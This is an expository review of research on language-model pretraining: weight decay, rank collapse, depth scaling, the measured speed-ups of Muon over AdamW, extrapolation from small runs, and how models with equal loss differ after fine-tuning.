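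Large language models still overfit a little. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, measured this by comparing a finished model's loss on its training text with its loss on held-out text. In models with a billion parameters, the gap narrowed steadily as they increased weight decay.

A small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in computation. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that the loss falls roughly as C^(−α), where C is computation and α can be as low as 0.05. A 2% change in loss then corresponds to about a 40% change in computation (0.02/0.05). A small tuning error can therefore hide a large reduction in computation or make one appear where there is none.

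Researchers usually convert differences in loss into a speed-up. Suppose AdamW's loss after D billion tokens is 2.4 + 2D^(−0.3), which gives 3.40 after 10 billion tokens. If another optimiser reaches 3.35 on the same amount of text, AdamW would need about 12 billion tokens to match it, so the speed-up is 1.2.

However, when the data repeat many times, validation loss can eventually rise while training loss keeps falling, as it did in experiments by Yang, Miao and Bordelon. Repetition can also distort comparisons between small and large models. A small model needs less text, so it may train on a scarce source such as code only once when a large model would train on it four times. The small model will then seem to need less regularisation. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) avoids this by shrinking each source along with the model, so that models of every size train on web text once and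 on code and mathematical text four times.

### Rank collapse and wasted layers

Transformers can lose information in a way that fully connected networks cannot. An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of several tokens' vectors, and repeated averaging makes the vectors alike.

Suppose a text has two tokens, and every attention layer gives a token's own vector a weight of 0.7 and the other's a weight of 0.3. The difference between the two vectors shrinks to 0.4 of its size at each layer, and to about 0.0001 of its original size after ten layers. This is called rank collapse because the matrix of token vectors has rank 1 once they are all the same. In *Attention Is Not All You Need* (2021), Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas showed that with attention layers alone, the collapse is even faster than exponential. As tokens become more alike, the attention weights also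 become more even.

With a skip connection around each layer, the difference between the tokens instead grows by a factor of 1.4 per layer, but the part they share doubles. Relative to the shared part, the difference still shrinks to about 3% of its initial value after ten layers. Dividing the attention output by the number of layers before adding it preserves about 57% of the relative difference after ten layers, and more than half at any depth.

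Real transformers also contain fully connected layers, which can push tokens apart. *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers* (Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues, 2024) included these layers and found an ordered phase, in which tokens collapse together, and a chaotic phase, in which they spread apart. Two rates calculated before training predicted the final test loss well: how fast the angles between tokens change with depth, and how fast gradients grow or shrink.

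Transformers can train without skip connections if something else stops their token representations from collapsing together. In *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023), Bobby He, Martens and colleagues modified the attention layers to do this. Their transformers without skip connections or normalisation matched standard ones, but only after several times as many steps. On a fixed set of images, the extra steps would only make the run longer. In one-pass training they also require several times as much text, so the slower network has a higher test loss after the usual number of steps.

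Most language models use skip connections and normalise the input of each block. They train well, but their later layers may contribute little. If every block adds an independent signal of the same size, the running total after 100 blocks is ten times the size of any one contribution, so the next block changes it only slightly. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the weak effect of deep layers to this kind of growth and proposes scaling down the normalised signal in deeper layers.

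CompleteP, a set of scaling rules from 2025, multiplies each block's output by 1/L, where L is the network's depth, and adjusts the learning rate so that every layer keeps learning features at any depth. An earlier rule used 1/√L to encourage variety between layers. Qiu and colleagues extended the 1/L rule to several optimisers and tested it on transformers with 3 to 192 layers, reusing the learning rate that suited the 3-layer model. The loss was consistently lower with the rule than without it. The larger factor, 1/√L, had worked better for Dherin and Munn's image classifiers, but those networks had no normalisation.

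### How much faster than AdamW?

Unlike AdamW, the speedrun optimiser Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole. Let M be the running average of the gradients for one matrix, written as

M = PΣQᵀ

where Σ holds the singular values, which are the sizes of M along its main directions. Muon moves the weights along PQᵀ, which amounts to setting all the singular values to 1. If two of them are 10 and 0.1, ordinary momentum moves 100 times as far in the first direction as in the second, while Muon moves equally far in both. Shampoo, SOAP and Kron also use matrices to rescale the gradient.

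Some researchers have claimed that new optimisers are twice as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that poor tuning of AdamW could account for a gain that large. Changing only the learning rate in the widely copied GPT-3 recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. When they tuned each optimiser separately, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The fastest optimisers all used matrices, but their lead shrank as models grew. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon was only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW, and its lower loss no longer improved performance on downstream tasks. AdamW averaged 67.15% across ten benchmarks, and Muon averaged 66.98%.

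Qiu and colleagues found no such decline in their experiments, where Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They tuned each optimiser on the smallest model and then adjusted its settings with width. They set learning rates using μP, a set of rules that keeps the size of feature updates steady as layers widen, and scaled weight decay as 1/width. When they instead scaled Muon's learning rate by the rule that suits AdamW, its speed-up at 1.4 billion parameters dropped below 1.1.

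Weight decay may explain much of the disagreement, because Wen and colleagues changed only Muon's learning rate as models grew. Their follow-up replaced weight decay altogether. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, start from the fact that normalisation cancels the overall size of many weight matrices. Doubling such a matrix leaves the network's output unchanged, but a step of a given length then turns the matrix through only half the angle. Weight decay matters here mainly because it limits the size of the weights and so keeps the angle from shrinking. Their method, Hyperball, sets the angle directly:

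new W = R × N(W − ηR × N(u))

Here u is the update from Adam or Muon, N rescales a matrix to length 1, and R is the initial length of W. With η = 0.01, each step turns W by at most about 0.01 radians.

Hyperball also made deep networks easier to tune. Across transformers with 4 to 512 layers, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 3 for AdamW and 4 for Muon with ordinary weight decay. With Hyperball, it varied by a factor of about 1.4 for both optimisers.

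The three sets of results for the largest models are:

| Experiment | Parameters | Muon's speed-up over AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, ordinary weight decay | 1.2 billion | about 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues, settings scaled with width | 1.4 billion | about 1.4 |
| Wen and colleagues, Hyperball | 1.2 billion | 1.2 to 1.3 |

The first and third rows count tokens, and the second counts the computation in the forward and backward passes. None includes the time taken to calculate Muon's updates. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) does include it, for two small language models and two small image models. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons with equal data. When compared by measured training time, Muon did better on the image models but AdamW did better on the language models, because calculating Muon's updates took over half of the training time. That share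 depends heavily on the code, and Wen and colleagues cite implementations with an overhead below 10%.

Muon was also more sensitive to poor tuning. With one randomly chosen configuration, Muon fell short of the best by an expected 13.66% and AdamW by 7.52%, measured by the area under the validation curve.

### From small runs to large ones

Small runs correctly identified the fastest family of optimisers but not always the fastest member. In Wen and colleagues' first study, Muon did best with one to four times the usual reference amount of text, 20 tokens per parameter, but SOAP and Kron overtook it at eight times. At sixteen times, a 130-million-parameter model did better even with NAdamW, a modest variation on AdamW, than with Muon. Rankings also changed within single runs as the learning rate fell.

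Extrapolating to larger models is riskier. Wen and colleagues predicted from 16 runs that Muon would finish with a slightly higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters later trained with the Hyperball version of Muon reached a loss 0.04 lower than with AdamW. This was a single comparison with hand-picked settings and a modified optimiser, so it does not refute the prediction for ordinary Muon, but it suggests that a trend from small models can depend on a detail such as how the optimiser controls the size of the weights.

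Xin found a case where tuning reverses the trend. The experiment compared constant weight decay in Muon with a variant that weakens the decay as the learning rate falls. The table gives the variant's advantage in bits per byte, a measure of loss on held-out text. Active parameters are those the model uses for any one token.

| Active parameters | Advantage at shared settings | Advantage after tuning both |
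|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 |
| 15 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 |

With shared settings, the variant appears to have a large advantage that shrinks as models grow. After tuning, the advantage is far smaller but increases with model size. This second trend is based on only three model sizes, with one run per setting at the larger two. At the smallest size, the variant did better in all four repeated comparisons.

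Xin then used the two smaller sizes to predict the best product of learning rate and weight decay for the largest. The predictions were 1.3 to 1.5 times too high. At those settings, the measured advantage would have been 0.0045 instead of 0.0051, a much smaller error than sharing settings caused.

Rankings of architectures, like those of optimisers, can change with scale. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared ten architectures in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* and found that the best one depended on model size. Such comparisons are even less reliable when they use one learning rate for all sizes. Even at a fixed size, the ranking can differ between short and long training runs, as it did in Wijaya's.

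### Equal loss, unequal models

Two language models can predict text equally well and still differ in what they can learn next. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, demonstrated this with artificial text generated from known rules, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. On one dataset it was 3.196. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations to recover parts of the sentence structure, with these results:

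| Model | Pre-training loss | Accuracy, task A (%) | Accuracy, task B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| Training designed to harm later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Look-up table of the correct probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The look-up table has a perfect loss but the least useful representations. Larger models also scored 2.0 to 6.9 points higher than smaller models with almost the same loss, across three kinds of text. Accuracy on later tasks kept rising after the pre-training loss had stopped falling, so a measure of training speed would not have captured the benefit of those extra steps.

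Hong Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to flatness. An image classifier that fits every example has almost no gradient left, but text is never fully predictable, so even a perfect language model keeps receiving noisy updates. They prove that, under certain conditions, this noise moves SGD towards flatter minima. On a third task, the ordinary model was less than half as sharp as the deliberately harmed one and 5.5 points more accurate. The effect was strongest near the lowest possible loss, which is hard to reach with real text.

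More recent experiments have found similar reversals with real text. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training because this reduces the loss. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, kept it constant instead. They also tested a constant rate in mid-training, an intermediate stage on selected text. The table shows the effect of not lowering the rate:

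| Stage with the constant rate | Parameters | Change in loss | Change in score after fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1 billion | +0.071 | +0.3 |
| Pre-training | 8 billion | +0.127 | +1.1 |
| Mid-training | 1 billion | +0.062 | +0.8 |
| Mid-training | 8 billion | +0.102 | +2.5 |

The first two rows compare a constant learning rate with the best of several falling schedules. The last two compare models that had the same constant-rate pre-training and differed only in mid-training. Yano and colleagues searched for the best fine-tuning rate for each model, so a poorly chosen fine-tuning rate is unlikely to explain the differences. The smallest gain, 0.3 points, means little on its own.

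Han and colleagues found the same conflict with weight decay. They trained billion-parameter models on 140 tokens per parameter, and the usual decay of 0.1 gave the lowest loss, 2.609. Decays of 0.3 and 1.0 gave losses of 2.621 and 2.706, but those models did noticeably better than the 0.1 model after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. At 4 billion parameters, one decay value gave both the lowest loss and the best fine-tuned performance. Despite the exceptions at the smaller size, lower loss tended to go with better fine-tuned performance.

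Flatness could matter here because fine-tuning moves the weights. Near the end of pre-training the gradient is small, and moving the weights a short distance raises the pre-training loss by about

½ × (distance moved)² × (curvature in that direction)

This rise measures forgetting. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce it with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Each SAM step moves the weights slightly uphill in loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours flat regions but roughly doubles the computation.

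Models pre-trained with SAM had a loss similar to or higher than that of models pre-trained with AdamW. But after 60-million-parameter models of both kinds had learned a code dataset equally well, their pre-training loss had risen by 0.1 with SAM and 0.5 with AdamW. Watts and colleagues also compared models with the same pre-training loss, in case SAM's advantage came from learning more slowly and so acting like a shorter training run. SAM still led to less forgetting. Using SAM only for a final 50 billion tokens reduced forgetting by 31% in a billion-parameter model fine-tuned on mathematics.

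The learning-rate schedule that gave the lowest pre-training loss was again not the best for fine-tuning. Among 60-million-parameter models, lowering the learning rate over the last 20% of training gave the lowest loss, but lowering it over only the last 5% gave the best balance between learning and forgetting during fine-tuning.

Flatness is a less certain explanation for why the learning rate matters. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that forgetting after fine-tuning increases as pre-training goes on. Its test of the cause compared two runs of a 3-billion-parameter model that were identical except that one had its learning rate lowered. If flatness were the explanation, the loss surface should have become sharper in that run, but it did not. The runs lasted only 2,000 steps, probably too few to settle the question.

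An optimiser's lead in pre-training can also disappear in fine-tuning. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pre-trained a small GPT-2 model with Muon and another with AdamW, obtaining losses of 2.974 and 3.010 respectively. The Muon model was also much better at predicting mathematical text before fine-tuning, with a loss of 3.200 against 3.510, but it could lose this advantage after fine-tuning on mathematics. They suggest that training with Muon tends to lead to memorisation, which is a weakness when a model has to learn a pattern from a small dataset.

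*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) fits this suggestion. Its models answered questions about individuals, some of whom appeared in the training data far more often than others. Muon matched Adam on the common individuals and did much better on the rare ones. Remembering rare facts lowers the loss on a broad collection of text, but it does not necessarily help with mathematical reasoning.

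The choice of fine-tuning optimiser can bias comparisons between models pre-trained with different optimisers. Yuxing Liu and colleagues found that, for the same amount learned, models forgot least when fine-tuned with the optimiser used in pre-training. Fine-tuning every model with AdamW would therefore put a model pre-trained with Muon at a disadvantage. Their own comparison used the same optimiser for both stages of each model's training, so an optimiser mismatch does not explain why Muon lost its lead on mathematics.
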